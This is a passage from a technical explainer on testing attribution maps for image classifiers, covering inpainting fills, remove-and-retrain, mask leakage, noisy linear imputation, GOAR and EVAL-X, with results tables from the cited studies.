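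evidence = log₂[p / (1 − p)] − log₂[g / (1 − g)]

Here p is the probability for the intact image and g is the average from step 3. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 gives 3.17 − 1.22 = 1.95. A negative result means the class becomes more likely without the patch.

For comparison, Zintgraf and colleagues also tried marginal sampling, filling the gap with patches from the same position in other photographs. The resulting maps gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, for instance in a picture of a saxophone, while the conditional maps concentrated more on the object. But this is a judgement by eye, and the two-pixel example shows why a neater map may not be more faithful. As Zintgraf and colleagues say, conditional sampling lowers the scores of pixels that are easy to predict, and it does so whether or not the network uses them.

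A patch of this size covers only 0.2% of a 224 by 224 image, and a normal distribution cannot generate something like a dog's eye. The method was also slow, taking 20 to 70 minutes per image depending on the network.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, replaced the normal distribution with an inpainter, a neural network trained to complete photographs with missing regions. They searched for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the class score high when the inpainter fills in the rest, instead of testing patches one by one. Every pixel starts with a 0.5 probability of being kept. In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of masks, fills the gaps, measures the class score and adjusts the probabilities. After 300 rounds, the probabilities serve as the attribution map. This took about one minute per image.

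The opposite search is for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score. Chang and colleagues saw more artefacts in the maps from this search, especially when the fill was the average colour. They suspect the search is too easy, because raising the probability of any of the 999 other classes is enough to succeed.

Chang and colleagues compared fills with a deletion test on 1,533 photographs, using the inpainter to replace the removed pixels. Maps made with the same inpainter reached a given drop in the classifier's score with the fewest pixels removed. They acknowledge that using one inpainter for both the maps and the test may have favoured these maps. However, maps made with a different generator, or with the local average of the surrounding pixels, also did better than maps made with the average colour, blur or noise.

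Agarwal and Nguyen, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, avoided this overlap. They used the same inpainter in three existing methods (the sliding square, LIME and a simplified form of Fong and Vedaldi's mask search), then scored the maps with an ordinary deletion test that sets pixels to zero. The table gives the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for ResNet-50 networks on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from the scene collection Places365.

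| Method | ImageNet, usual fill | ImageNet, inpainting | Places365, usual fill | Places365, inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.256 | 0.194 |
| LIME | 0.136 | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.158 |
| Mask search | 0.153 | 0.131 | 0.198 | 0.187 |

Inpainting improved the result in all six comparisons, even though the test set removed pixels to zero, which is closer to the grey that the sliding square and LIME normally use than to inpainted content. Random maps scored 0.208 on ImageNet and 0.215 on Places365, where the grey sliding square did worse than random. Because setting pixels to zero creates artefacts of its own, the sizes of the improvements may not mean much.

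Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 of the partly grey images that LIME makes, and the classifier assigned about a fifth of them to just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom. When the grey regions were inpainted instead, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes. Agarwal and Nguyen also masked a large square entirely outside the object's bounding box. On average, this changed the class probability by 0.09 when the square was grey and by 0.04 when it was inpainted. Part of the 0.04 could be a real effect of removing the background, since classifiers do use backgrounds.

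### When the generator paints the object back

One of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs shows a freight car. The classifier's confidence dropped from 0.83 to 0.39 when a grey square covered part of the car. The inpainter filled the same area by completing the car.

Restoring the hidden part of a freight car is correct by the conditional definition, because the visible part leaves little doubt about the rest. But the tester wanted to know whether the classifier relied on the hidden part, and a picture with that part restored cannot show this. This also casts some doubt on diffusion inpainting's first place among Blücher and colleagues' strategies, since an inpainter that restored every object would also rank first.

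Scattered masks are likely to make this problem worse, because when a map marks isolated pixels, every gap has intact neighbours and a good inpainter can restore nearly all of the picture. Removing those pixels would then change almost nothing, so scattered maps may score too low with inpainting, whereas they score too high with grey filler.

When the mask covers the whole object, the inpainter has less information from which to reconstruct it. Agarwal and Nguyen removed the bird from 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in four ways. A classifier recognised 92.3% of the intact photographs, but only 26.4% of those filled with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with noise. They conclude that inpainting removes the evidence more thoroughly than blur or grey. Accuracy alone is a doubtful measure of this, because filler that confuses the classifier also lowers it, which may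 be why noise had the lowest figure. Because the inpainted pictures look realistic, however, their 8.9% does suggest that the inpainter rarely redrew the bird.

Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, found a way to keep the inpainter from restoring the removed object. They work with microscope images of lymph nodes, which a classifier checks for cancer. Their inpainter is a diffusion model, which creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They trained it only on normal tissue, so it had no examples of tumours to learn from.

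The test divides an attribution map into five levels of importance. The diffusion model replaces the regions one level at a time, starting with the most important and leaving the lowest level untouched. After each replacement, the classifier gives a new tumour probability, and the area under the resulting curve is the map's score. To make the new tissue fit its surroundings, the model repeatedly adds noise to the image and removes it again, ten steps at a time. On a standard measure of perceptual similarity, the improvement was nearly twice that of the best existing fill. The test's precision in predicting how well explanation methods perform rose from 42% to 71%.

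Afshar and colleagues measure what would happen if the tissue in the gap were healthy, which differs from the conditional average. If a gap lies in the middle of a tumour, the most plausible content is more tumour, and an ideal reader would hardly change its diagnosis. A pathologist may well find the comparison with healthy tissue more useful, but the drop in confidence then includes the effect of seeing healthy tissue as well as the loss of the original pixels. The approach also needs a normal state to restore, which lymph nodes have but a photograph containing a dog does not.

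### When little of the picture remains

An inpainter fills gaps using the surrounding pixels, which a deletion test gradually removes. Agarwal and Nguyen tested an inpainter on 50 photographs of birds. It produced a realistic background when they hid the bird, but when they hid the background, it put feathers and beaks in it. They note that the inpainter had not been trained for the second task.

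The search that Chang and colleagues preferred keeps only a small region, so the inpainter constantly has to fill in the rest of the image. On Agarwal and Nguyen's ImageNet test, maps from this search scored 0.164, compared with 0.131 for their own mask search with the same inpainter. They attribute the gap to the direction of the search, although the two methods also differ in how they search. Insertion tests face the same difficulty from the first step because they begin with everything removed.

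These results date from 2018 and 2019. Image generators have improved a lot since then, but they can still invent things when large parts of a scene are removed. For this reason, *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026), which used a current image editor, discarded every object that covered more than 30% of the picture, and a full deletion curve removes far more than that.

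Computing time is another constraint. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter needed 0.2 seconds per image on one graphics processor. At that rate, LIME's 1,000 pictures take over three minutes, and the 4,356 positions of their sliding square take nearly 15. A diffusion model is slower still because it runs its network many times for each picture, and a proper conditional average requires several fills per mask. Dividing the map into five levels keeps the number of fills small, but the test then cannot distinguish maps that differ only within a level. Noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise, is simpler, though Afshar and colleagues note that the filled regions look blurry.

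### Swapping the generator

Even a realistic fill reflects what the generator learned, which may differ from what the gap could really have contained. A generator trained mostly on images of brown dogs will tend to fill in brown dogs, and the classifier's average confidence across the fills will reflect that bias.

Frye and colleagues measured this kind of error on a survey with ten yes-or-no questions about drug use. The survey has so few possible sets of answers that they could calculate the correct conditional averages by counting. They scored each method by the mean squared difference between the classifier's output on the full data and the value estimated from part of it. The lowest achievable error was 0.0436. The marginal version scored 0.0634 and a small generator 0.0536, so the generator removed only about half of the avoidable error.

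Training a second network to predict the classifier's output from partial input, without generating the missing values, worked better, with an error of 0.0441. On handwritten digits, the errors were 0.0448 for the marginal version, 0.0257 for the generator and 0.0121 for the second network. However, the second network has to be retrained for every classifier. A modern generator would almost certainly do better than the one from 2020, but its error on photographs is unknown because nobody can calculate the correct averages for them by counting.

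A researcher can repeat the experiment with a different generator. Wen and colleagues did so in their study of 19 vision-language models, which produce text about images. They took 307 photographs and used the image editor Nano Banana 2 to remove between three and six objects from each, one at a time, producing 1,306 edited scenes. Each model described every scene, and the object whose removal most changed the meaning of the description counted as the most important. People did the same task. The models agreed with people on the most important object in 57% to 65% of the photographs, while two groups of people agreed with each other in 73%. Object size also influenced the models more strongly than it influenced people.

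Because the editor could have caused both findings, Wen and colleagues remade all 1,306 scenes with the same masks but an inpainter of a different design, which leaves visible traces in some images. The gap between models and people remained for all 19 models, as did the differences in what influenced them.

They also checked for changes outside the masks. In one scene, removing a television had also removed the pink glow it cast on the wall. If the editor altered more of the scene when it removed larger objects, this could have made size look important. But mask size correlated only weakly (−0.17) with how well the rest of the image was preserved. Only one model differed significantly from people in its response to such changes, and it was less sensitive to them.

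This is a convincing check against the quirks of a single generator, but it can't rule out a weakness that both generators share, such as difficulty generating what lies behind a large object. The comparison with people helps because they saw the same edited scenes, though people and models might still react differently to traces of editing. Wen and colleagues also discarded the failed removals that annotators found, so the findings apply to objects that an editor can remove cleanly.

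### Birds that can lose a part

Computer-generated scenes let researchers remove an object without guessing what lies behind it. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth designed 50 species of cartoon-like bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove the beak, they render the scene again without it, so the correct background appears without any filler or generator.

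A bird without a beak would still be out-of-distribution for a network that had seen only complete birds. The 50,000 training images therefore include birds with missing parts. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label divides the probability equally among them, so the network learns to base its prediction on the parts it is shown. Hesse and colleagues argue that neither inpainting nor adding altered examples to existing data had made the training and test images match exactly.

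They then remove one part at a time from 500 test images and check whether the parts with the highest scores in an explanation are the ones whose removal changes the output most. Because the network was trained on images like these, a change in output is much easier to attribute to the missing part than in a photograph.

Redundancy remains a problem. The designs include nine tails, but the other four parts can be combined in 288 ways and there are only 50 species, so most birds can be identified without their tails. Removing the tail may therefore change little, even if the network uses it when it is present, because the network may classify the bird equally well without it. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that scoring parts one by one assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network need not do.

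A bird with no beak also differs from a bird whose beak is hidden. If the picture shows that the beak is absent, a network can learn to treat this as missing information only from its training labels. A network trained on ordinary photographs has not learned this, so it might classify a bird without a beak as some other animal, even if the picture is flawless.

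## Retraining on masked images and what the mask's shape reveals

An image with grey holes is out-of-distribution only for a network that wasn't trained on such images. *FunnyBirds* solved this problem by including birds with missing parts in the training set. Hooker and colleagues had already applied a similar idea to ordinary photographs in 2018. In their protocol, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), the tester deletes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the damaged images.

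### The protocol and its rankings

ROAR grades an attribution method as follows:

1. Train a network on intact images and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored 10% of the pixels with the data set's average colour. Make further copies of the data set with 30, 50, 70 and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network, from random starting weights, on each altered training set.
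4. Measure its accuracy on the test images altered in the same way.
5. Train five networks for each setting and average their accuracies.

Low accuracy suggests that the method succeeded in finding the pixels that contain the class information. The new network had the chance to learn to ignore grey patches, so the grey itself should not cause its errors.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap. They also ran the reverse test, keep-and-retrain, which keeps the highest-scored pixels and replaces the rest. For the two tests, they made 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each, for a total of about 2,700 training runs. The table shows some of the ImageNet accuracies.

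| How the removed pixels were chosen | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17% | 72.03% | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29% | 71.18% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35% | 41.55% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 69.24% | 39.23% | 10.41% |

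The three standard methods generally did no better than random choice, although guided backpropagation did slightly better at 10% on all three data sets. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which here averaged 15 estimates, did as well as a single estimate or worse.

The exceptions were two variants of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Both beat random choice by more than 50 points at 90% removal. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image. The researchers left the reason for the advantage to future work.

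ROAR is still used. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) supports a new attribution method partly by showing that removing half the pixels according to its attributions lowers retrained accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30%, which is lower than with competing methods. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls for distribution shift, but they note that the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments.

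### The retrained network is not the one being explained

An attribution map describes the original network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of a new one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, they say, either those pixels were not useful to the original network or other pixels contain the same information.

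The first half of this reply works well in the extreme case. If no network can identify the class from what is left, an accurate original network must have used something in the removed part. But accuracy would fall just as far if someone cut out every object by hand, without running the original network. So accuracy can fall even when the map has nothing to do with the network it is supposed to explain.

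A retrained network can use cues that the original ignored, so a correct map can score poorly. If a map correctly marks the wheels by which a network recognises cars, a new network trained without them can learn to use the windows instead, and accuracy stays high. Hooker and colleagues suggest testing several levels of removal and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy, as in their example with 16 features. This can show that information was redundant, but not which copy the original network used.

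They do exclude models that ignore some of their inputs, such as decision stumps, because a random ranking can then appear to beat the best possible one. They consider neural networks safe because every input can contribute to the prediction. That seems too generous, since a network can give some inputs so little weight that it practically ignores them. This is the main objection in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025), which argues that nothing guarantees a trained network uses every relevant feature. Even if a map accurately shows which pixels the network uses, removing them can leave plenty of class information in the image.

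### How the shape of a hole reveals the class

Retraining creates a second problem because the new network can learn from the shape of the grey area as well as from the pixels around it. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how this mask leakage affects the result.

Their argument uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, usually in bits. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. I(A; B | M) is the same quantity for someone who already knows M.

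Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal and filling. The information that x′ and M together give about C can be added up in either order:

I(C; x′, M) = I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M)

I(C; x′, M) = I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′)

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives the identity that Rong and colleagues derive:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left-hand side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second term is the class information in the mask. The third term is the class information that the mask would still add once the filled image is known, and it offsets the second.

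If the filler is a recognisable flat colour, anyone can tell from the filled image which pixels were masked. The third term is then zero, so all the class information in the mask counts towards the result.

Rong and colleagues illustrate this with a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Suppose the two answers are equally common, the background is uninformative, and a perfect map marks exactly the object. The tester removes the object and fills the hole with either grey or a perfect continuation of the background.

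| Filler | I(C; x′ given M) | I(C; M) | I(C; M given x′) | I(x′; C) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Perfect background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

If the removed pixels are filled with grey, a new network can answer correctly every time by detecting the hole, so ROAR would rate the perfect map as useless. When the filler matches the background perfectly, the network can't detect the hole, its accuracy falls to chance, and ROAR gives the map its top score.

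An intermediate amount of information narrows the best possible accuracy to a range. With half a bit of information about two equally likely classes, the best possible accuracy can be anywhere from 75% to about 89%.

Leakage can lower a map's grade when the tester removes the most relevant pixels first, and raise it when the tester removes the least relevant first, because high accuracy is then the goal. Rong and colleagues describe a map that makes the tester start removing pixels at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. The map doesn't show which pixels matter, but a retrained network could classify every image correctly from the position of the filler.

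### Classifying images from the mask alone

To find out how much class information real masks contain, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks. Each input was a black-and-white pattern showing which pixels an attribution map had selected. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, accuracy reached nearly 80%, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images.

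They also trained a small network to tell filled pixels from original ones. The network made almost no mistakes when the filler was the average colour, so a retrained classifier could easily recover the mask.

A mask can reveal the class in two ways. It may trace the outline of a horse, which is real information about the photograph. It may also reflect the original network's decision, because the map explains a particular prediction. The 80% figure doesn't distinguish between them, but either would mislead a tester who took the retrained accuracy as a measure of what the remaining pixels show. Carter and colleagues' pixel subsets raised a similar suspicion, because they were selected to support a network's prediction.

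Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues had found an extreme case the year before, in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). They studied L2X, a method that trains two networks together. The first selects pixels, and the second predicts the class from only those pixels. When the first network was limited to one pixel from each handwritten digit, the second still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

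One pixel can't show which digit it came from. Instead, the first network identifies the digit and selects a pixel position to represent it, and the second network learns this code. Jethani and colleagues proved that a single selected pixel is enough for such a code if the image determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes. They warned that the model retrained in ROAR could learn these codes too, and proposed judging explanations with a network trained on random masks that don't depend on the explanation.

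*Don't be fooled* (2023) distinguishes attribution methods that receive the true label along with the image from those that receive only the image. The pixels ranked highest by the first kind can predict the label better than the whole image does. This is impossible for the second kind, because processing an image can't add information about its label. But a mask computed from the image alone can still reveal class information in that image that the tester believed had been removed.

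How much information a mask leaks also depends on the task. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) used artificial data sets with known logical rules. Several methods rarely encoded information in the masked positions when the rules were simple, but the masks consistently encoded it when the rules depended on whether exactly one of two conditions held.

### Filling a pixel from its neighbours

A filler that is hard to recognise would hide the mask. Rong and colleagues proposed noisy linear imputation, which relies on neighbouring pixels usually being alike. In CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between pixels that share a side and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours.

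Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus some noise:

missing pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours) + noise

The weights add up to 1. Direct neighbours count twice as much because the shortest route to a diagonal neighbour takes two steps on the grid. Suppose the direct neighbours have brightnesses of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, and the diagonal ones 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6:

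2.4 / 6 + 1.8 / 12 = 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the random draw is −0.04, the filled pixel has a brightness of 0.51. Without noise, a network could learn to spot any pixel that exactly equals the weighted average of its neighbours.

If a neighbour is missing too, the two values depend on each other. Say two missing pixels, a and b, share a side, and their known neighbours contribute 0.45 to a and 0.40 to b. Then:

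a = 0.45 + b/6 and b = 0.40 + a/6

The solution is a ≈ 0.53 and b ≈ 0.49 before noise is added. A large hole produces thousands of such equations, but each contains only a few unknowns, so a computer can solve them quickly.

Rong and colleagues also tried a generative network. Its filler was even harder to recognise, but the network gave a dog new markings and produced visible artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. They preferred the linear version, which needs no training.

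### What the new filler improved

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under each version of the test. The table shows the rank correlations between versions, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, retrained networks | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 |
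| Retrained against original, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained against original, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients ranked last of four related methods in one removal order and first in the other, as would be expected from leakage. With the new filler, it ranked first in both orders.

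Because the retrained and original networks now gave such similar rankings, Rong and colleagues concluded that testers could skip retraining. They called their test remove-and-debias (ROAD). Grading one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware.

However, rankings can be similar even when accuracies differ. The next table compares retrained networks with the original network when the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients determined which pixels to remove.

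| Pixels removed | Average colour, retrained | Average colour, original | Linear filler, retrained | Linear filler, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.9% | 44.1% | 69.7% | 67.7% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 14.7% | 67.5% | 45.6% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 10.9% | 60.4% | 24.6% |

At 10% removal, the linear filler reduces the gap between the two networks from 31 points to 2, but at 90% a gap of 36 points remains. Even a smooth, slightly noisy blur is unlike a photograph when it covers most of the picture, so ROAD is much easier to defend for small removals.

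The gain in consistency also did not fully carry over to Food 101, which has larger and more detailed photographs. Agreement between the removal orders rose from −0.26 to 0.26 with retraining, but fell from 0.32 to −0.03 without retraining, which is how ROAD works. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were often so close that small differences changed the ranking. Results from retrained and original networks still correlated well, at 0.81 in both orders, so the evidence for skipping retraining is stronger than the evidence for consistent rankings.

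As Rong and colleagues say, perfect agreement between the removal orders may not be desirable, because one method may be good at finding the most important pixels and another at finding the irrelevant ones.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) avoids leakage differently, by using networks with a backdoor that makes them predict a chosen class when an image contains a planted pattern. The tester takes an image with the pattern and replaces the pixels highlighted by the attribution map with those from the clean image, which contain no extra information about the chosen class. However, the test applies to deliberately altered networks, and a map that locates a planted pattern may do less well on ordinary evidence.

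### Why real maps did worse than random ones

Mask leakage could explain the most surprising ROAR result. A random mask contains no information about the class, so a retrained network gains nothing from its shape. The shape of a mask from a real attribution map can help the network, which raises its accuracy and worsens the map's score. A map could therefore remove more evidence than a random mask does and still score worse.

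This does not seem to be the whole explanation, because real maps can do worse than random ones even when the mask is hidden. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports this result for CIFAR-10 and two simpler image sets, using noisy linear imputation and retraining.

Cai and colleagues give a second explanation, based on negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scored pixels first, so it removes pixels with strongly negative scores last, even though these are highly relevant as evidence against the class.

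A handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7 share a vertical stroke, which is strong evidence for a 1 and can count against a 7. ROAR then removes the stroke from the 1s, where its score is positive, and leaves it in the 7s, where its score is negative. In the altered data set the stroke appears only in the 7s, so a new network can learn to use it as a sign of a 7. Cai and colleagues show an example in which the pixels left from a 7 look like a 1.

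A pixel can receive a negative score even if it raises the logit of the correct class. If it raises the logits of other classes by more, the correct class's softmax probability falls.

No filler can fix this, however realistic, because the class information lies in which original pixels are kept. That would fit Park and colleagues' result. Hooker and colleagues also had some evidence for it in 2018. When they squared the scores, which discards their signs, all three standard methods went from worse than random to slightly better.

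Cai and colleagues repeated ROAR with new networks and compared it with keep-and-retrain, leaving a tenth of the pixels in each case. The table shows the results for integrated gradients.

| Data set | Random tenth left | Lowest-scored tenth left (ROAR) | Highest-scored tenth left (keep-and-retrain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| STL-10 | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

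Cai and colleagues conclude that keep-and-retrain is the better test. Integrated gradients beat random choice on all three data sets and outperformed two other gradient methods, as they expected from theory. Hooker and colleagues had dismissed keep-and-retrain as poor at telling methods apart. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed signed and unsigned maps, which exaggerated the differences under ROAR.

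The MNIST row is a reason for caution about both tests. Networks retrained on either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored tenth of pixels identify the digit almost perfectly, and far better than those retrained on a random tenth. We would expect this if the networks infer the digit partly from which pixels were kept. Such leakage helps a map under keep-and-retrain, so it could partly explain the good grades. Preferring a test because it ranks the expected method first is also somewhat circular.

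Cai and colleagues' other proposal deals more directly with the objection that ROAR tests a different network. They freeze the original network's hidden layers and refit only its last layer on 10% of the training images. This is about 100 times as fast as full retraining, and the network can't develop a new way of processing images.

With the hidden layers frozen, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 31.6% with the highest-scored tenth of the pixels and 19.1% with a random tenth. Full retraining had given 83.9% and 63.3%. So most of the accuracy of the fully retrained networks came from changes to their hidden layers, not from features the original network already had. Freezing those layers brings back some of the distribution shift, though, because they still process images full of filler.

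Integrated gradients did no better than random under the new test with a Swin transformer on ImageNet. Cai and colleagues suspect that the attribution method is at fault, because its steps can cancel out the contributions of interacting pixels, but the result alone can't rule out a fault in the test.

### A random block beats random pixels

Leakage occurs when a mask adds information. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) raise the separate problem that a mask's shape also affects how much information it removes. They compared two masks that depend on neither the network nor the image's content. One removes randomly scattered pixels, and the other removes a single randomly placed rectangle. The table shows the accuracy of retrained networks on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

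| Pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle is an excellent attribution map by ROAR's standard, though it doesn't show what the network uses. Its score is not an artefact of the filler, because the networks were trained with it. A large rectangle can hide the whole bird, while scattered removal leaves an intact pixel near almost every missing one.

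Retraining has therefore reversed the bias in the ordinary deletion test, where scattered masks do more damage because they create so many unnatural edges. After retraining, solid masks do more damage because they remove more information.

This casts doubt on the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which removed whole objects. Part of their lead over random pixels could come from having solid masks, though probably not all of it. At 10% removal on Birdsnap, VarGrad lowered accuracy 18 points more than scattered pixels did, while the random rectangle on CUB-200 lowered it 10 points more. The comparison is rough because the data sets and networks differ. A better test would use equally solid masks in the wrong places, such as Brocki and Chung's borrowed masks.

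### Less information about the network, but a better score

Song and colleagues also prove that an attribution map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the network. In their example, an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. The map marks either the first or the second pixel as important, depending on the network and the attribution method. The tester removes the marked pixel and trains a new network.

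- If the map marks the first pixel, the new network has only the second, and its accuracy is 50%.
- If the map marks the second pixel, the new network still has the first, and its accuracy is 100%.

If the two cases are equally common, the average is 75%. A map that always marks the first pixel lowers the average to 50%, which is a better score, but it is the same for every network and so contains no information about any of them.

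The example is a little artificial, because a network that relied on the second pixel would do no better than guessing. In a more realistic version, the first pixel matches the label 95% of the time and the second 90%, and a network uses only the second. That network is 90% accurate, and a correct map marks the second pixel. After that pixel is removed, a new network can reach 95% using the first. If a map wrongly marks the first pixel and that one is removed instead, a new network can reach only 90%, so ROAR ranks the wrong map higher.

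To test whether this matters for real images, Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before using them to choose pixels. They used either a Gaussian filter, which averages nearby scores, or max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest one nearby. Neither operation uses the network or the photograph, so by the data processing inequality, neither can add information about the network to the map.

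They made 81 comparisons for each filter and protocol, covering three data sets, nine maps (including controls) and three levels of removal. The table shows how often blurring lowered accuracy and so improved the score.

| Protocol | Max-pooling | Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

Individual differences were often small, and Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, gave no clear result. Even so, the direction of the differences was very consistent, and the effect remained with the filler that hides the mask.

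Song and colleagues then measured the total variation of each mask, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is low for solid shapes. Total variation alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across attribution methods, depending on the data set and the share of pixels removed.

This refutes the assumption that a better ROAR or ROAD score shows that a map contains more information about the network, but it doesn't show that every improvement from blurring is spurious. If a map were correct except for random noise in each score, averaging neighbouring scores would cancel some of the noise and bring the ranking closer to the truth, even though the blurred map would contain no more information than the original. The data processing inequality limits how much information the blurred map can contain, but not how well a simple ranking of its scores reflects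 that information. The random rectangle is therefore stronger evidence against ROAR, because it contained no information about the network.

ROAR's original criticism of the deletion test also remains valid. Retraining can show that an image still contains class information even when the original network fails to recognise it, however good or bad the map that chose the pixels. Song and colleagues recommend against ranking methods by ROAR or ROAD scores alone and suggest reporting total variation alongside them, but they do not ask researchers to abandon either test.

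### Subtracting the map instead of deleting pixels

Park and colleagues attribute ROAR's problems to removing whole pixels. Each pixel stays intact until the tester removes it, so a network can remain accurate as long as one informative pixel is left. Suppose two images differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. One map scores the pixels 1, 2 and 0, matching the differences, and another scores them 2, 1 and 0. Under either map, the images become indistinguishable only after both informative pixels are removed, so the test rates the maps equally.

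The result also depends on how the data are represented. If a change of coordinates expressed the whole difference between the two images as a single number, removing that number would erase the difference. The ROAR curve would change even though the images and the network's task stayed the same.

Their geometric version, GOAR, treats the attribution map as a direction in which to move the image. It subtracts the map from the image in increasing amounts, so the evidence fades gradually. Subtraction leaves traces that a retrained network could use to identify the class, which is another form of leakage. GOAR therefore adds a little noise to each altered image and uses a diffusion model to turn it back into something like a normal image. It then retrains the network and counts how many images the network has misclassified at any stage so far, because an image moved far enough can become recognisable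 again.

In a test with two artificial classes, Park and colleagues mixed a correct map with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR gave the noisier maps worse scores, while ROAR and ROAD showed no difference. They also used three tabular data sets and simple models whose important features are known. On all three, GOAR's scores correlated positively with six measures of correctness, with correlations from 0.15 to 1.00. ROAR's correlations were all negative.

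When Park and colleagues left out the diffusion step, every attribution method again did worse than random, so GOAR relies heavily on the diffusion model to remove the traces. They note that the model may miss traces that vary slowly across the image. It also adds about three to four minutes of computing time to each pass over CIFAR-10.

Subtracting a map from an image makes most sense for gradients, which describe a direction in which to change the pixels. If a map gives a dog's face a score of 0.8, subtracting it mostly darkens that part of the photograph, because the map holds scores and not an image of the face. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did best under GOAR, perhaps partly because subtraction suits gradients. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is only to rank them by importance.

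## Preparing a model with random masks

In the ROAR protocol, a mask can reveal the class because it is derived from an attribution map for that image. Random masks don't depend on the image, so they can't reveal its class. A tester can therefore train one network on randomly masked images until it has adapted to missing pixels, then use it to evaluate every attribution map.

### What a network learns from random masks

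Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the filled image. If the tester draws M without looking at the image, knowing M doesn't change the odds of any class, so I(C; M) = 0. With a recognisable flat filler, the identity that Rong and colleagues derived then reduces to:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M)

All the class information in the filled image now comes from the remaining pixels.

Jethani and colleagues use this idea in EVAL-X, a network for grading explanations. During training, they mask each pixel with a probability of 0.5 and keep the image's original label. They prove that with perfect training, the network would output the true probability of each class given the visible pixels. The network can still learn to be uncertain when the labels are kept. If the same patch of grey fur appears in pictures of wolves and of dogs, the network does best by dividing its confidence between the two classes.

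EVAL-X revealed the one-pixel code that L2X had learned for handwritten digits. Given the same single pixels, EVAL-X classified only 11.4% of the digits correctly, close to chance, while L2X classified 96.0% correctly.

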